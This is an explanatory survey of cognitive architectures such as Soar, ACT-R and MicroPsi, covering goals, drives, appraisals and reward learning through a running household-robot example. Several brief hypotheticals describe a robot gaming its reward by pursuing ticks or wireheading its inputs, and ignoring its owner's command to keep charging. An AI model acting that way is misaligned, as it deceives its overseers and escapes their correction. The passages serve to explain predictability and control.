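# Human-Like Cognitive Architectures and Motivational Systems for Artificial General Intelligence

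## What a cognitive architecture is and what a motivational system adds

A cognitive architecture is a design for the fixed parts of a mind: its memory stores, its rules for learning, and the cycle by which it decides what to do next. It does not include what the mind knows. In *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, Langley (2017) compares the architecture to a building's floors, rooms and doors, which stay in place, and the knowledge to the tables, chairs and people, which come and go. Some researchers build cognitive architectures in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Besides skill at solving problems, such a system would need a motivational system, the mechanisms that make some problems more worth solving than others by assigning worth to possible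 actions and thoughts.

### Newell's programme and its two aims

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, did much to shape the field. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he argued that the mind works as a single system, that experimental data leave most existing models badly underdetermined, and that psychology therefore needs one set of assumptions to cover all of cognition. He counted motivation and emotion as part of cognition, alongside problem solving, memory and language. He also wanted a unified theory to explain how a mind acts in real time, functions independently within a social community, and could have arisen through evolution. He proposed Soar, a general problem solver, as a candidate for such a theory.

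Work on architectures has two aims, which sometimes conflict. One is to explain human thought, which requires a model to make the mistakes that people make. The other is to build an agent that solves as wide a range of problems as a person does, and for this aim those mistakes are flaws. If a household robot forgot the milk about as often as its owner, it would succeed as a model of human memory but be less useful as an assistant. According to Langley, ACT-R, an architecture from the psychologist John Anderson, mainly serves the first aim. Soar has served both. The notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom*, a podcast interview with one of Soar's original developers, describe an architecture as a model of the human mind's fixed structures and also give general intelligence as Soar's purpose.

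A cognitive architecture meant to explain people has to include hunger and fear, because people have them, but one meant for building an agent can leave them out as long as a person is available to supply the agent's goals.

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures, at least a third of them active. Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected 195 names from surveys and online catalogues, then kept the 84 that had a working implementation, several peer-reviewed publications and at least one practical application. Of those 84, 49 were still under development. They found more than 900 projects that used the 84 architectures; over a third were psychological experiments and nearly a quarter were in robotics. Only a few of the architectures explicitly pursue AGI. They left out deep learning on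 the ground that its techniques did not yet form a unified framework, so their figures do not cover agents built on language models.

Motivation is a small part of all this. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe five architectures in their discussion of drives. In one of them, ASMO, the drives are a liking for the colour red, for praise, and for the happiness of the user and the robot. In Kismet, a social robot, the drives are to engage people, to engage toys and to rest. They also single out two other systems for fuller treatment of affect: CLARION, which relates drives, emotions and personality to decision-making, and MAMID, which models how emotions arise and how they affect thinking. Kotseruba and Tsotsos generally class drives and emotions as internal factors that bias the choice of an action without determining it.

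Seven out of 84 is not a full count, because the five are examples and do not include MicroPsi, which has one of the more developed systems of needs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also discourage comparisons, since it is often unclear from publications whether a feature belongs to the architecture or to one application of it. The view that few architectures model motivation in any detail is therefore more an informed impression than a measured result. Langley shares it, and lists emotion, personality and the origin of goals among the topics that architecture researchers have mostly neglected, despite forty years of progress on memory and learning.

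### Where an agent's goals come from

A household robot with a battery, a task list and an owner may be able to plan a route, load a dishwasher and find a lost sock, but it also needs a reason to do any of these things and a way to decide which to do first. Hawes (2011), in *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems*, starts from a similar robot and observes that a great deal of research addresses how to achieve a goal, but much less addresses how and why an artificial agent should come to have one. He divides the problem into encoding drives (how the system represents its needs), generating particular goals from those drives in the current situation, and selecting which goals to act on.

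The belief-desire-intention model is a common scheme for programming software agents. An agent of this type has beliefs about the world, desires (states it would like to bring about) and intentions (desires it has committed itself to, with plans for reaching them). For example, a household robot might believe that the kitchen floor is dirty, desire a clean one and intend to mop before noon. The model describes in some detail how desires become intentions, but the programmer has to supply the desires. This is sensible for many applications, where a person is available to say what the machine is for, but it leaves a gap when the robot has to run for a month while its owner is away.

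A designer could give the robot goals through fixed machinery, such as a built-in need for charge, or through rules about when to adopt which goals, stored in its memory as ordinary knowledge. Langley sketches the second option and hypothesizes that an agent's personality could simply be its collection of goal-generating rules and their priorities. He notes that these rules could in principle change over time. This matters to anyone overseeing the agent, because if its goals depend on its knowledge, whatever changes its knowledge can also change its goals.

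### Simon's argument for choosing and interrupting

More than two decades before *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell's long-time collaborator Herbert Simon explained why an agent with many needs requires special mechanisms for managing its goals, in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that human thinking serves many motives at once while computer programs did not.

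Simon assumes that the human nervous system is basically a serial processor. In about a tenth of a second, it can affect only a few familiar units of memory, perhaps seven. His evidence is the narrow span of attention. He also argues that parallel components that depend on one another's results need a coordinator, which will itself work serially. The obvious way to organize such a processor is as a hierarchy of routines, each called by the one above it. Everything the system does then serves the goal at the top, which explains why programs of the time seemed to pursue only one goal.

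The robot can turn to a second need only when its current routine ends. Until then, its other goals stay in a queue. Simon lists four ways a routine can end: it reaches its goal, it reaches a result that is good enough (he calls this satisficing), it runs out of time, or all its methods fail. For example, the robot may run out of time on the sock after twenty minutes and turn to the dishes. A single goal can also have several criteria, such as mopping the floor without waking the owner.

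Queuing works only if the needs take up, on average, a small fraction of the available time and each goal arises well before it becomes a matter of survival. The second condition can be demanding. Suppose the robot's battery holds 100 points, work uses 10 points an hour, and the trip to the charging dock uses up to 5. If the longest chore takes two hours, the goal of charging must arise by the time the battery falls to 25 points, because the robot may need 20 to finish a chore it has just begun and 5 to reach the dock. If the longest chore takes four hours, the threshold rises to 45 points, and the robot will often return to the dock much earlier than it needs to.

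An interrupt removes the problem because the robot can stop mopping at 5 points plus a margin for error. Simon's interrupt system requires a process that watches more or less continuously for urgent conditions and can set the current program aside. He proposes that a bodily need rises with the hours of deprivation and interrupts the program when it reaches a threshold. Danger signals from the environment and associations in memory, such as those that arouse anxiety, can also interrupt it.

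According to Simon, much of what people call emotion is this system at work. He considers emotion mostly useful, but harmful when a stimulus is so persistent that it keeps interrupting the response it triggered. A low-battery alarm would do this if it made the robot stop and re-plan every few seconds on its way to the dock. Practice reduces the interruptions, so a skilled cyclist, unlike a novice, doesn't break off a conversation to watch the road.

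Simon's argument is theoretical. He draws on earlier physiological and learning studies, reports no experiment of his own, and concedes that the theory probably does not cover, for example, intense emotion at a piece of music. The argument depends less on the premise about serial brains than it seems to, because a robot that could compute a thousand things in parallel would still have one body, which cannot be at the sink and on the dock at once. The argument leaves open which needs an agent should have. Evolution has settled most of that for people, but somebody has to decide it for the robot.

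### The basic terms, with one robot

A *need* is an internal variable that the agent works to keep near a target. The robot's charge is one, with a target of, say, 80 points. An *urge* is the signal that a need is away from its target, weighted by importance. Simon's level of deprivation is an early version. In the simplest scheme, the urge is the gap between the need and its target, multiplied by a weight. At 30 points of charge, the gap is 50, so a weight of 2 gives an urge of 100. If the robot also needs contact with its owner, with a gap of 60 and a weight of 1, that urge is 60. The urge to charge is stronger, so the robot heads for the dock.

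*Homeostasis* means keeping a variable within a target range rather than making it as large as possible. Kismet's three drives work this way, as does the robot in *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot* (Hsiao and Roy, 2005), which balances its physical needs against interaction with people. A homeostatic need stops motivating the agent once it is met, so at 80 points the robot no longer seeks electricity.

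A *drive* is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid a kind of outcome, whether or not the agent represents that outcome explicitly. A *goal* is a state of affairs that the agent explicitly represents and tries to bring about, such as "on the dock by three o'clock". Hsiao and Roy's robot looks after itself through automatic habits whose goals are only implicit, so by these definitions its self-care involves drives but no goals. Ron Sun, the designer of CLARION, makes the same distinction in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, where an agent generates explicit goals on the fly from implicit drives. An owner can read a goal off a list and delete it, but may be able to detect a drive only from the robot's behavior.

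A *modulator* is a parameter that changes how the agent thinks but not what it pursues. When the battery runs low, the robot's arousal might rise, so that it compares fewer routes and acts sooner. An *appraisal* is a judgment of what a situation means for the agent's needs and goals. When a vase breaks, the robot registers that this is bad for its standing with the owner, that its own arm broke it, and that glue might help.

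In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do by trial and error, using a signal produced by a rule called the *reward function*. For example, the robot might receive one point for each item ticked off its list. The robot could come to pursue finished chores or merely ticks, because the reward function is not itself one of its goals. *Wireheading* is tampering with one's own motivational system or inputs so that one's goals register as met. The robot would be wireheading if it altered its own inputs so that chores registered as done.

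An *expected-utility maximiser* is an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, that value is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

where P is the probability of an outcome and U is how much the agent values it. Let the robot be low on charge with the floor still dirty. Mopping first gives a 90% chance of a clean floor now, worth 10, and a 10% chance of a dead robot in a puddle, worth −50, so its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. Charging first gives a clean floor later for certain, worth 7. The maximiser charges first. It does so without any need for charge, because power helps with almost any other goal, which is what makes staying charged an instrumental subgoal.

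Homeostasis and maximisation can be compatible. An agent that maximises a utility function peaking at 80 points of charge will stop charging there, at least in simple cases. How much the two differ depends largely on the shape of the utility function and on whether any part of the agent actually calculates utility.

### Predictability and controllability

*Predictability* is how well an outsider can say in advance what an agent will do, including in new situations. *Controllability* is how reliably people can set, correct or stop what it pursues. People can easily confuse the two because familiar machines, such as dishwashers, have both.

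Suppose the robot always leaves for the dock at exactly 15 points of charge and ranks charging above any command from its owner. The owner can predict almost to the minute when it will leave. But if it is holding a ladder for her at that moment, it will let go even if she tells it to stay. The robot is highly predictable, but its charging is not controllable.

A household robot could have a stop button that always works and a task list whose edits take effect at once, but choose the order of its chores by curiosity, using weights it adjusts every night from the day's experience. Its owner can redirect it whenever she likes, but at breakfast she cannot say whether it will spend the morning in the attic or the garden, or what will interest it there. She can use the stop button only once she has noticed something worth stopping, and by then the robot may have finished.

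## Soar, a general problem solver that is given its goals

Soar, Newell's candidate for a unified theory of cognition, dates from the early 1980s. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), it was originally meant to support many kinds of tasks and many methods for solving them. Its developers have since added reinforcement learning, long-term memories for facts and experiences, and a system for spatial and visual information. A Soar agent creates its own subgoals, but programmers or users give it the top-level task. A household robot running Soar could work out that it needs to find the bucket before mopping, but someone would have to ask it to mop.

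### The decision cycle

John Laird, one of Soar's original developers, describes its parts in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). Working memory holds the agent's picture of the current situation, including its goals. It is a graph of triples, such as (kitchen floor, condition, dirty), all connected to a central node called the state. Procedural memory holds if-then rules that test working memory and change it. Semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds snapshots of past situations. The agent must retrieve a fact or snapshot into working memory before its rules can use it.

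Most of the rules serve to propose, compare and apply *operators*, the steps that an agent can take in the world or in its own reasoning. Soar repeats the following cycle for as long as the agent runs:

1. Input: perception updates working memory.
2. Propose: every rule whose conditions match fires, in parallel with the others. Some rules add inferences about the situation, some propose operators, and some add preferences among the operators.
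3. Decide: Soar selects a single operator.
4. Apply: the rules for that operator change working memory and may issue a command.
5. Output: Soar passes any command to the motor system.

A preference can reject an operator, rank it above another or above all others, or reserve it for when no other is available. Rules can also mark several operators as equally good, in which case Soar picks one at random. Operators can also have numerical utilities, which the agent learns from reward. When researchers use Soar to model people, they assume that selecting and applying an operator takes about 50 milliseconds.

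### An impasse and what Soar learns from it

Sometimes the rules don't determine what Soar should do next. There may be no proposed operator, several operators with no basis for choosing between them, or a selected operator that no rule can carry out. Preferences can also conflict, as the review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes. Soar treats any such failure as an *impasse*. It creates a substate, a new node in working memory that records the type of impasse and links back to the original state, and resolving the impasse becomes a subgoal. The same decision cycle then runs inside the substate and can reach another impasse, so substates can nest.

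Water jug puzzles are a common way to illustrate Soar, and *NL2GenSym* (2025), a project in which language models write Soar's rules, uses one. Suppose an agent has a five-litre blue jug, a three-litre red jug and a tap, and must end up with exactly one litre in the red jug. It has filled the red jug, poured the water into the blue one and refilled the red jug, so each jug now contains three litres. The agent can see how much water is in each jug and whether a jug is full, but the blue jug's capacity is stored in its semantic memory.

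The agent's rules propose four operators: fill the blue jug, empty the blue jug, empty the red jug, or pour red into blue. The agent has no preferences among them, so there is a tie. In the substate, it tries each operator on an imagined copy of the situation. Filling the blue jug would leave five litres in the blue jug and three in the red, emptying the blue jug would leave none and three, and emptying the red jug would leave three and none. To imagine the pour, the agent retrieves the blue jug's capacity, which is five litres. The blue jug has room for two more litres, so one litre would remain in the red jug, which is the goal. The agent therefore adds a preference for pouring to the original state. This breaks the tie, so Soar deletes the substate and the agent pours red into blue.

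Soar then stores the outcome as a new rule, a process called *chunking*. While the agent reasons, the architecture records how each element of working memory came about. Chunking traces the new preference back through that record to the parts of the original situation on which it depended, and turns them into conditions. In plain English, the new rule would read roughly as follows:

> If the goal is one litre in the red jug, both jugs contain three litres, and pouring red into blue is an option, prefer it to every other option.

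The next time the agent meets this situation, the rule fires in the propose phase and there is no impasse. The rule's conditions don't include the time of day or the three failed alternatives, because the preference did not depend on them. They also omit the blue jug's capacity, but that is because chunking leaves out the intermediate steps of the reasoning, including retrievals from long-term memory.

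### Function in Soar and human data in ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are both meant to be human-like, but their developers mostly evaluate them differently. According to Laird, Soar's main aim is to build general agents and its second is to model human behaviour, and ACT-R has the same aims in the reverse order. Soar developers mainly check whether an agent can do its task. ACT-R modellers compare a model's response times and errors, for example in a memory experiment, with those of the human participants.

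ACT-R can make such predictions because it attaches an *activation* to each fact in memory, which rises whenever the agent uses the fact and then decays. The usual equation for this part of activation is

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−0.5)

where *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since the *j*th use. Leaving aside context and noise, the time to retrieve the fact is proportional to e^−*B*, which is 1 divided by the sum in the brackets. If the agent last used a fact 100 seconds ago, and never before that, the sum is 0.1. A second use 25 seconds ago adds 0.2, so retrieval becomes three times as fast. Below a threshold, retrieval fails. The same quantity therefore yields predictions about both speed and forgetting, which experimenters can test, although a modeller who is free to adjust the constants can make a mediocre theory fit fairly well.

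ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, so an agent must repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. Soar has no such limit. Laird judges that this makes complex agents easier to build in Soar but less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory.

Soar and ACT-R also learn differently. ACT-R combines two rules that fire in sequence into a new rule, which starts with a low utility and replaces the old pair only after many repetitions. Soar can use a new rule after learning it once. To match human learning of procedures closely, Laird's group had to modify Soar so that it also needed repetition. Learning from a single example makes a robot better, but a Soar agent's success at a task is weak evidence that people do it the same way.

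Despite these differences, ACT-R and Soar have enough in common that John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a *Common Model of Cognition* in 2017. It consists of perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory (for facts and experiences) and motor control. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) summarises how ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, an architecture that combines rules with probabilities, each meet the model's assumptions. In the model, behaviour comes from a sequence of cycles lasting about 50 milliseconds each, with no separate module for planning, and the aim is to act reasonably with limited resources rather than optimally.

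The Common Model has no module for motivation. Goals are in working memory alongside everything else, and the model does not specify how they get there. Laird lists innate appraisals and system-wide physiological influences among the things ACT-R and Soar might still need.

### Where a Soar agent gets its task

In the 1990s, a team that included Laird built TacAir-Soar, an agent that flew simulated military aircraft. During a 48-hour American training exercise in October 1997, its simulated pilots flew missions, coordinated with people and each other, and accepted new orders in flight. Programmers had written the pilots' tactics as several thousand rules, and the pilots got their missions from their orders. Rosie, a later agent from Laird's laboratory, learns new tasks and simple games from instructions in English. An instructor can give Rosie a goal its programmers never thought of, but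 the goal still comes from a person. More recent uses are narrower. The University of Michigan's list of Soar publications for 2025 includes a factory assistant, lane changing for autonomous vehicles, and mission understanding for groups of drones.

A Soar agent creates some of its own goals, since every impasse produces a subgoal. But each substate is linked to the state above it, up to the single top state with which the agent begins, and Soar deletes a substate once its impasse is resolved. If the mopping robot forms a subgoal of finding a bucket, for example, that subgoal does not persist after the floor is clean. The agent also does little reasoning about which goals it should have. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which draws on Laird's account, describes Soar's ability to reason about its own thinking as partial and mostly concerned with action.

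Reinforcement learning lets a Soar agent adjust its choices by experience. Nason and Laird, in *Soar-RL*, added it so that an agent could use statistics about the past success of its actions when selecting an operator. After each step, the agent moves an operator's utility *Q* some way towards the reward *r* plus the discounted utility *Q*′ of the next operator:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* + γ*Q*′ − *Q*)

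If an operator with a utility of 2 brings a reward of 5 and leads to an operator with a utility of 4, the first operator's utility rises to 2.66 when the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount γ is 0.9. The agent learns how to get reward, but something else has to determine what is rewarded. Often this is a set of rules, which Laird considers convenient and flexible until a new task requires new ones. One possible solution is to base reward on how well any task is going.

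### Appraisals as a guide and as a reward

Appraisals are a natural source for such a reward because they describe what a situation means for whatever goal the agent has. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) built them into Soar in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*. They combined Newell's account of the steps in immediate behaviour, such as attending to a stimulus, comprehending it and forming an intention, with the psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory of emotion. They implemented eleven of Scherer's sixteen appraisal dimensions, including how sudden an event is, how relevant it is to the goal, and how *conducive* it is, meaning whether it helps or hinders the goal.

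Marinier and colleagues argue that the agent needs this information anyway, because it needs some measure of relevance to choose what to attend to and must notice discrepancies to check its predictions. On their account, emotion is a by-product of ordinary thinking.

The agent's emotion is the current set of appraisals, and its intensity depends heavily on surprise. If *p* is the agent's confidence in its prediction and *d* is the discrepancy between the prediction and what happened, the surprise factor is

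(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *pd*

and the intensity is this factor multiplied by an average of the other numerical appraisals. Suppose the agent presses a button to turn off a light and is 90% confident that it will work. If the result is close to the prediction, with *d* at 0.1, the factor is 0.18. If the light stays on and *d* is 0.9, it is 0.82. An agent that was barely affected by the working button has a strong negative reaction to the broken one.

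Emotions also affect the agent's mood, which moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion and decays by 1% on each cycle. Mood and emotion together make up a *feeling*. In Marinier and colleagues' agent, feelings directly affect only one behaviour, which is giving up a goal while working on a detour. The agent can give up only when its feeling is negative, and the weight on giving up grows exponentially with the feeling's intensity. A setback is therefore less likely to make the agent quit after a good run than after a bad one.

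They tested the agent in a grid world similar to Pac-Man, with 1,000 trials in each of five mazes. In four, the goal was 44 moves from the start. The first of these was open, the second had walls along the path, the third required one detour, and the hardest required four. In the fifth maze, the goal was unreachable. Harder mazes generally took longer, and negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the impossible maze. There the agent gave up slightly sooner than in its failed attempts at the maze with four detours, because it detected that its detours weren't bringing it any closer to the goal.

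The agent also sometimes gave up in mazes that it could have solved. An overseer who lets a machine abandon hopeless tasks cannot be sure that it will abandon only those. Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could give up without having emotions, and they had no human data or similar system with which to compare their results. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce sensible behaviour in a small world, but not that an agent needs it.

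The maze agent did not learn from its feelings, but Marinier's 2008 thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, treats emotion as an intrinsic motivator for reinforcement learning and uses it to set the learning and exploration rates automatically. A feeling has a sign and an intensity, so it can provide a reward at every step, even when the goal is far away. The idea has remained experimental. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* points out that the standard version of Soar has no appraisal-based reward.

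Such a reward would make the agent's expectations part of its motivation. Once the agent has checked the outcome, the equation gives zero intensity to a success the agent confidently expected and the highest surprise factor to one it had confidently ruled out. A learner that sought intense positive feelings might therefore do better by keeping its expectations low. This is an inference from the equation. The maze experiment could not have shown this effect because its agent was designed to be always optimistic.

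Adding appraisals also doesn't change where the agent's goals come from. The experimenters chose the location that the agent was trying to reach, and the agent judged relevance and conduciveness in relation to that goal. The nearest thing to a drive was a built-in dislike of walls. Marinier and colleagues left hunger and thirst to future work.

### What a programmer can inspect and change

A programmer can pause a Soar agent and read its current goal, the operators under consideration, the preferences among them and the rules that produced those preferences. These are all represented as symbols, and the programmer can replace a goal or delete a rule. This makes Soar unusually easy to inspect and correct, at least while its rules are few enough to read.

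Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the numbers that the architecture keeps about those data, including utilities and activations. The agent's rules cannot read or directly change these numbers. This blocks one simple form of wireheading, in which an agent would assign a high utility to whatever it was already doing. The wall offers less protection where ordinary rules compute the reward, because an agent could still satisfy the conditions of those rules without doing what their author intended.

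Learned rules are harder to manage. Suppose the five-litre blue jug breaks, and its owner replaces it with a four-litre blue jug and corrects the capacity in the agent's semantic memory. When the agent again has three litres in each jug, the rule it learned from the earlier impasse fires first, so it pours without retrieving the new capacity. If it had reasoned the problem through, it would have retrieved the capacity and seen that pouring would leave two litres in the red jug.

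The owner changed the fact, but the rule based on it remained the same. This example follows from Laird's description of chunking and is not a reported failure. A programmer could delete the rule, but would first have to know that it exists. An agent can create a rule from a single episode and may create thousands over months of running, any of which can fire in parallel with the rest. Even a programmer who reads every rule may not foresee what they will do together.

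### Rules from language models

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several recent projects generate them with large language models. *NL2GenSym* generates rules for Soar from descriptions in ordinary language. *NL2CA* (2025), tested in driving simulations, produces rules for cognitive agents from people's accounts of their own decisions. Wu and colleagues worked in the other direction, according to *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025). They used ACT-R's expert decisions to fine-tune a system built on the language model Llama-2, to see whether they could transfer ACT-R's knowledge to it.

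*CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent that recommends products or content to users, turns to a language model when it reaches an impasse. This addresses an old weakness of Soar, which can resolve an impasse only with knowledge it already has. Chunking then stores the model's answer as a permanent rule, so the agent does not need to query the model again, but a bad answer can also be stored this way.

A robot agent in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) uses a language model to interpret speech and supply common sense. Soar can catch some of the model's errors by checking its answers against the agent's knowledge of the current situation. The robot could reject an answer that the mop is in the kitchen if it had just seen the mop in the hall, but it would have much less information for checking an answer that bleach is safe for a wooden floor.

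## Psi and MicroPsi, where goals come from needs

A Soar agent can work out how to reach a goal, but a person has to supply the goal. In Psi, a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, the agent has needs and finds its own goals to meet them. In *Das Leben von Ψ*, Dörner, Schaub and Detje argue that the unified theory of cognition Newell wanted would not be enough, because people rarely think for long without getting annoyed, feeling proud or worrying about looking foolish. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach later built MicroPsi, an architecture based on the theory. A simpler version, OpenPsi, is part of the OpenCog architecture.

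Dörner and colleagues' simulated agent is a small steam engine on wheels, on an island with 45 places. It needs water for its boiler and, for its burner, oil from plants such as sunflowers and hazelnuts. It should also avoid places where falling rocks damage its shell. It can move in eight directions and can take, sieve, suck up, hammer or shake what it finds. At first it has no information about where the water is.

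### What the agent needs

The needs for oil, water and an intact body are physiological. Social needs concern other agents, and cognitive needs concern what the agent knows and how well it can act. *PSI* (2013), a later account of the theory, counts five basic human needs. Bach's list in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* is longer, though he notes that it still lacks sexual needs.

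| Group | Need | What satisfies it | What frustrates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Food and water | Eating and drinking | The passage of time |
| Physiological | Physical integrity | Healing or repair | Injury |
| Social | Affiliation | Affection and acceptance | Rejection and reproach |
| Social | Internal legitimacy | Keeping to norms the agent has made its own | Breaking those norms |
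| Cognitive | Competence | Success, including the satisfaction of any other need | Failure, or a need that stays unmet |
| Cognitive | Uncertainty reduction | Events that match expectations | Surprises and unknown objects |
| Cognitive | Aesthetics | Better-ordered mental representations, or certain sights such as particular landscapes | Things that disgust the agent |

An event can satisfy the need for certainty and still be unpleasant. Dörner and colleagues give the example of a thunderstorm that soaks a person, as he had predicted.

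Survival is not on the list of needs. Bach regards it as an abstract concept, and the agent can stay alive without that concept by eating, drinking and avoiding injury.

### From a gap to a goal

Dörner and colleagues picture each need as a tank with a mark at the target level. The level falls when, for example, the agent uses up water or is surprised.

In the simplest version, the urge is the weighted gap between the level and the mark. Dörner and colleagues also let the signal build up over time by taking the logarithm of the sum of the gaps so far. A gap of 0.2 that lasts 50 steps gives ln 10, or about 2.3, while a gap of 0.8 that lasts five steps gives ln 4, or about 1.4. A mild need that lasts long enough can therefore outweigh a severe but recent one. The 2019 version of MicroPsi multiplies the weight by the square of the gap, so a need that is 80% unmet produces 16 times the urge of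 one that is 20% unmet. It also calculates a separate *urgency*, which rises as the time left to satisfy the need runs out. A larger gap means a stronger urge in every version, but which of two needs wins sometimes depends on the version.

The agent gets a pleasure signal when a need moves towards its target and a displeasure signal when it moves away. It learns to treat situations that brought pleasure as goals attached to that need's urge, and to avoid situations that brought displeasure. In an example from Dörner and colleagues, someone who has satisfied his hunger at a sausage stand on the market square in Coburg will think of the stand the next time he is hungry.

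The agent keeps a continuous record of what it perceives and does, most of which fades quickly. A change in a need strengthens the entries just before it, and later use strengthens them further. Strong links last much longer than weak ones. With the constants in Dörner and colleagues' example, a link of strength 0.9 loses about 0.01 per unit of time, while one of strength 0.2 loses almost 0.06. An agent that has not visited a puddle for a long time can stop treating it as a goal, even though it still gets just as thirsty.

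Pleasure depends on change, so an agent whose need for water is already satisfied gets none from drinking. Bach gives each need a *gain*, which scales the satisfaction from a good event, and a *loss*, which scales the penalty for a bad one, and the two can differ. His settings for an extravert combine a strong gain for affiliation with a weak loss, so such an agent might get more satisfaction than penalty from repeatedly quarrelling and making up. This is an inference from the settings, and Bach reports no such case.

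### Why the needs have no fixed ranking

In Psi, all the needs send their urges to one selector at the same time, and the selector can choose any of them. This differs from a simple reading of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which a person seeks company or knowledge only once hunger and danger are out of the way.

Dörner and colleagues allow a designer to give the needs for food and water a higher weight than the others. This makes hunger more likely to determine the agent's goal, but does not guarantee it. A starving agent that does not know where to find food may still do better to explore. Its ignorance makes exploration more likely, because not knowing how to satisfy a need counts as uncertainty, which is itself a reason to explore. Under a strict ranking, the agent would have to postpone exploring until it had eaten.

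The needs also affect one another. Eating raises the agent's sense of competence as well as its energy, because satisfying any need is a sign that the agent can cope. Persistent hunger lowers that sense of competence, and the agent may then look for an easier success elsewhere. Acceptance from others also raises it, because an agent with friends can expect help.

### Choosing a motive and keeping to it

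A *motive* combines an urge with a goal that would satisfy it. Bach (2015), in *MicroPsi*, shows an agent with sensors for its urges alongside its sensors for the outside world, and a mechanism for selecting among motives. One motive at a time controls what the agent does. Dörner and colleagues' rule for the simplest case is

motive strength = strength of the need × expected success

and the selector picks the strongest motive. Expected success depends on what the agent has learned. MicroPsi keeps an estimate of the agent's skill at each task, and a measure of general competence, which is a running average of its past successes and failures. The product resembles expected utility, but the selector scores each need separately and does not add up what an action would do to all of them.

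The household robot has an urge of 100 to charge and an urge of 60 for contact with its owner (a gap of 60 points with a weight of 1). If it went by urges alone, it would head for the dock. But suppose boxes often block the way, so the robot expects to reach the dock only half the time, while its owner is in the next room and talks to it nine times out of ten. Charging then has a motive strength of 100 × 0.5 = 50 and contact has 60 × 0.9 = 54, so the robot goes to see its owner.

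A minute of conversation reduces the gap in contact to 50 points, which brings that motive down to 45. Charging is now the stronger motive, so the robot leaves for the dock. On the way, its need for contact grows again, and when the gap passes about 56 points, the robot turns back. It could spend the afternoon in the hall, running down its battery and satisfying neither need.

The *selection threshold* prevents this by making the current motive harder to displace. A simple way to write it is that a new motive takes over only if

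*m*(new) > *m*(current) + θ

where *m* is motive strength and θ is the threshold. Let θ be 10 and let the robot be on its way to the dock, with a strength of 50 for charging. Contact must now exceed 60 to take over. At 54 it would have turned the robot round if there were no threshold, but with the threshold the robot carries on to the dock. If the gap in contact reached 70 points, that motive would have a strength of 63 and the robot would turn round after all.

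The threshold also makes the robot's choice depend on what it was already doing, so knowing all its current urges and expectations isn't enough to predict what it will do next. With strengths of 50 and 54 and a threshold of 10, a robot already heading to the dock keeps going, while a robot already talking to its owner stays with her.

Dörner and colleagues let the threshold vary. When it is high, the agent is hard to distract from its task, but it may ignore an unexpected danger or a puddle beside its path. When it is low, the agent notices more but finishes fewer tasks. Simon's interrupts require the same compromise, since a system that any alarm can interrupt will get little done.

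### Modulators

The selection threshold, *arousal* and the *resolution level* are all modulators. In Psi, arousal rises with the number and strength of the active urges. It prepares the agent for action, for example by raising the boiler pressure if the agent is a steam engine. It also helps set the other two modulators.

The resolution level is the precision with which the agent compares things, such as the place in front of it and a place in memory. At a high resolution level, the agent notices that a hazel bush is on the wrong side and concludes that it is somewhere else. At a low resolution level, it takes the two places to be the same, plans roughly and acts sooner. The 2019 version of MicroPsi raises the resolution level as the urge behind the current goal gets stronger and lowers it as the goal becomes more urgent. The agent therefore thinks carefully about an important problem with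 no deadline and responds quickly in an emergency.

Another modulator sets how often the agent interrupts its task to check its surroundings. In Psi, these checks become more frequent as certainty falls. If certainty falls far enough, the agent does almost nothing but scan for danger.

After a surprise, certainty drops sharply and then partly recovers. In Dörner and colleagues' example, an unexpected event with a strength of 0.1 first lowers certainty by double that amount, from 0.9 to 0.7, and certainty then recovers to 0.8. The brief extra drop raises arousal sharply, so the agent usually abandons what it was doing and looks around, which an observer would describe as a fright.

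### Emotions without an emotion module

In Psi and MicroPsi, an emotion is a configuration of modulators together with pleasure or displeasure and the state of the urges, rather than a labelled state such as "fright". In *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, Dörner and Starker describe anger as the result of a sudden fall in competence, which raises arousal and lowers the resolution level. The agent then recalls only some of its options and takes swift, risky action. In the 2019 version of MicroPsi, joy is a positive state with high arousal, and bliss is one with a high resolution level.

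The theory allows low competence to have opposite effects. According to Dörner and colleagues, an agent with little competence hesitates and plans for longer, while Dörner and Starker expect a sudden fall in competence to make it rash. Both seem true of people. But an experimenter could use the theory to explain either caution or haste after a failure, unless it specifies how fast and how far competence must fall to make an agent rash.

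A more basic objection is that people distinguish far more emotions than the modulators can represent. Shame and fear can both involve displeasure, high arousal and a narrow focus of attention. Envy differs from guilt mainly in what a person thinks about somebody's standing, which an arousal setting can't encode.

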